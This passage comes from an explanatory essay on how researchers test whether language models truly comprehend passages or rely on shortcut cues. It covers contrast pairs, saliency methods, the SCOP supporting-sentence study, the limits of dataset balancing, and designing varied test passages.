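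RoBERTa, the best of the five, scored 99.4 F1 on the original comparison questions and 98.9 on the reversed ones. A system that always chose the film named first, or the more famous film, couldn't score that high on both. But RoBERTa's score fell to 77.2 when the researchers used comparison words missing from the training data. Someone who can compare two ages can do it whether the question uses "younger" or "more junior", so the model had partly learned what to do with particular words. On questions that depended on whom a pronoun referred to, its score fell from 92.0 to 70.7 after an edit changed the answer.

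The saliency scores were much harder to interpret. Ray Choudhury and colleagues calculated them in two ways. Occlusion hides a token and measures how much the model's score for its answer changes. Integrated gradients adds up the score's sensitivity to each token as the input changes gradually from blanks to the real text. They measured how often high saliency on the expected words coincided with correct answers to both versions of a comparison question. With occlusion, the rate was 67.0% for RoBERTa and 16.3% for the smallest model. With integrated gradients, it was 33.8% and 86.3%. The two methods give opposite results about which model is using the right words, so neither can establish that a model followed the steps.

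High saliency on the right word might not show that a model has the knowledge behind its answer. The smallest model correctly answered 87% of questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older", words that were common in its training data, but only 28% of the others. It may have depended on "earlier" because it had learned a pattern tied to that word.

Asking about each step separately avoids having to interpret a model's activations. Ho and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Tang and colleagues split questions that combine two facts into smaller questions. Models often answered the full question correctly but got one of its parts wrong. For the Tambora question, an evaluator could ask what dimmed the sun and what killed the corn. A model that can't answer those but still names Tambora probably arrived at the name some other way.

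### Right answers with the wrong sentences

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, had models answer questions and identify the sentences that support each answer. One question is where the author of the play *Hannibal and Scipio* went to college. The passage gives the author, Thomas Nabbes, in one sentence and his college, Exeter College, in another. A model could find "Exeter College" by looking for a place of education, without working out who wrote the play.

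These are the percentages of questions on which four models from 2024 gave the right answer with the wrong supporting sentences:

| Model | One sentence needed | Several sentences needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.3 | 22.5 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models use shortcuts when they can't find all the supporting sentences. The scoring makes that conclusion less secure. A model had to name exactly the sentences in the answer key, so it failed if it added one that gave useful background. The key may also be wrong in places, since the researchers built parts of it with automatic tools. When three people checked 50 samples from each dataset, they unanimously accepted only 81% of the samples.

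A model may also name sentences that did not produce its answer. It could take "Exeter College" from a cue and then pick out the sentences that a careful reader would cite. Naming the right sentences shows that a model can identify the evidence, but not that it did so before it had an answer.

### When "yes" counts as knowledge

Before testing, Xiao and colleagues tried to remove questions that models could answer from stored knowledge. For questions with span answers, they combined each question and its correct answer into a yes/no question, such as whether the author of *Hannibal and Scipio* studied at Exeter College. They gave the yes/no question to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B without the passage, and kept the original question only if both models answered no. They report that the filter removed 33,827 of 37,023 questions, or 91%, which they call surprising.

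The 91% removal rate is surprising partly because of how the questions were counted. The starting total, 37,023, is the full size of the six source datasets. Earlier steps had discarded questions of the wrong type, such as those that needed more sentences than the task allowed. The 33,827 removed questions must include these, so the share removed because of stored knowledge is lower than 91%.

The filter's design is a bigger problem, because the supplied answer was always correct. A model that answered yes to everything would seem to know everything. Suppose two models know none of the answers, but each independently answers yes to 70% of plausible suggestions. For 91% of the questions (1 − 0.3²), at least one model would answer yes, so a removal rate that high is possible without any stored knowledge.

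Asking about wrong answers too would show how readily a model agrees. If it said yes to 80% of correct answers and 70% of equally plausible wrong ones, the correction for cues would apply again, with 70% as g:

(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 33%

By that estimate, the model would know a third of the facts, although it had confirmed 80% of them. The filter was also weak on multiple-choice questions, because it removed an item if either model chose the right option. If both models guessed independently among four options, the filter would remove 44% of the items.

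Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on the questions it could supposedly answer from memory and on the rest. It did only slightly better on the "memorised" questions, scoring 62.75% against 62.58% on HotpotQA and 49.17% against 46.07% on RACE. This could mean the filter failed to separate known facts from unknown ones. But the scores seem to measure how well the model identified the supporting sentences, and a model that knows where Nabbes studied may be no better at finding the sentence that says so.

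### Training on a challenge set

A challenge set is a test that concentrates on one difficulty. *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2024) studies a challenge set that a program generates from templates. Each passage is a football report with two versions. In one version a player scored a goal from 25 metres away, and in the other she *almost* scored it, so there the answer to a question about goals has to come from a different sentence.

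A small RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD answered questions about plain passages and about versions altered to contain a word such as "almost". Of the questions it got right on the plain version, it got only 11% right on the altered one. After 1,000 altered passages were added to its training data, the figure rose to 92% on new passages, with no loss on SQuAD. The model seems to have learned what "almost" means.

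Schlegel and colleagues tested this by moving the word "almost" so that it no longer changed the answer. A player who scored from "almost 25 metres away" still scored, so the sentence still contains the answer. A model trained on 500 plain and 500 altered passages got 94% on the original measure but answered only 0.03% of these new items correctly, because it had learned to skip any sentence containing "almost".

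If an edit always has the same effect on the answer, a model can use the edit itself as a cue, which is a weakness of pairs in general. A model that ignores "almost" fails the pair, but a model with a crude rule about the word can pass. If the test adds a third version, in which the word is present and the answer stays the same, both models get at least one version wrong.

This result also makes public challenge sets awkward to use. Ho and colleagues regret that so few are public, because researchers need shared sets to compare their methods. But a public set can end up in a model's training data, and in the experiment above, 500 to 1,000 examples were usually enough to raise the score without giving the model the ability being tested. That model was small and trained specifically on these tasks, so today's models may learn more of the ability from the same examples, but a high score on an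 old public set can't establish that they have.

### Can a dataset be free of cues?

Designers could try to remove the cues from a dataset instead of writing special test items. They can add items until each cue occurs equally often with every answer, or delete the items that a simple model gets right. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that neither method can remove all the cues.

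Schwartz and Stanovsky first describe an arms race between dataset filtering and larger models. A model filtered easy items out of HellaSwag, and the best early system scored 47%. Within a year or two, a larger model scored 93%. On DROP, the best score rose from 47 to 88 F1. Higher scores could reflect better reading, but Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models also find subtler cues that the filter missed.

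Their main argument uses a set of four tiny reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word in the four phrases occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. The set therefore meets the strict condition that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues proposed for competency problems. A system can still get every label right by memorising the phrases, but it would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

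The designers could also balance the phrases, for example by adding "very good" with a negative label. But then nothing in the data would distinguish a positive review from a negative one, and no system could learn the task. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document would remove the meaning from real text in the same way. Balancing too little leaves cues in place, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful level of balancing in between.

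They also doubt that removing every correlation would be desirable. A reader asked who the president of the United States is will normally assume the question is about the present. The answer is Donald Trump if the context is 2019, but Josiah Bartlet if it is the first season of *The West Wing*. Texts leave most of their meaning unstated, so readers need default assumptions, and a model trained on data without these correlations might never learn them.

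This objection is much stronger for training data than for tests. Testing a model on balanced data does not remove the default assumptions it has already learned, and can show whether it drops one when the passage overrides it. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend large test sets and little or no training on the task. Evaluators now usually test language models this way, though a model may still have learned similar cues from its general training data.

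They would also let models decline to answer. A test that always requires a label rewards guessing from cues when the text is unclear. For example, they gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could have been pleased or disappointed, but the model classified the review as positive with 99.99% confidence.

### One question in five versions

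A designer who can't remove every cue can still choose which explanations to rule out. The span question about the lost corn shows how this works. Suppose the designer writes five versions of the passage, using two invented volcanoes, Mount Velra and Mount Osk. The last three columns show whether a system would be right if it recalled the historical fact, chose the first volcano in the passage, or chose a volcano that dimmed the sun:

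| Version of the passage | Answer | Recalls the fact | First volcano | Dimmed the sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Tambora | Right | Right | Right |
| Velra replaces Tambora | Velra | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Velra dims the sun, and Osk, named second, has no effect | Velra | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Velra has no effect, and Osk, named second, dims the sun | Osk | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
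| Velra dims the sun in the south and Osk in the north | Osk | Wrong | Wrong | Can't decide |

The invented names serve the same purpose as the fictional passages in RepLiQA, and swapping the volcanoes' roles creates a contrast pair. A model that answers all five versions correctly isn't using any of these three strategies alone. It could still be choosing the volcano whose sentence contains "northern" because the harvest failed in the north, in New England, without connecting a dimmed sun to frost. A sixth version could test for that, perhaps by having the sun dim after the harvest.

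Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model lacks something the task requires, as long as the edited item is clear and its answer key is correct. A pass rules out only the strategies that would have failed, and nobody can write every variation of a passage. But to keep passing new versions, a model needs a strategy that depends on more of what happened, where and in what order, and that strategy becomes steadily harder to call a shortcut.
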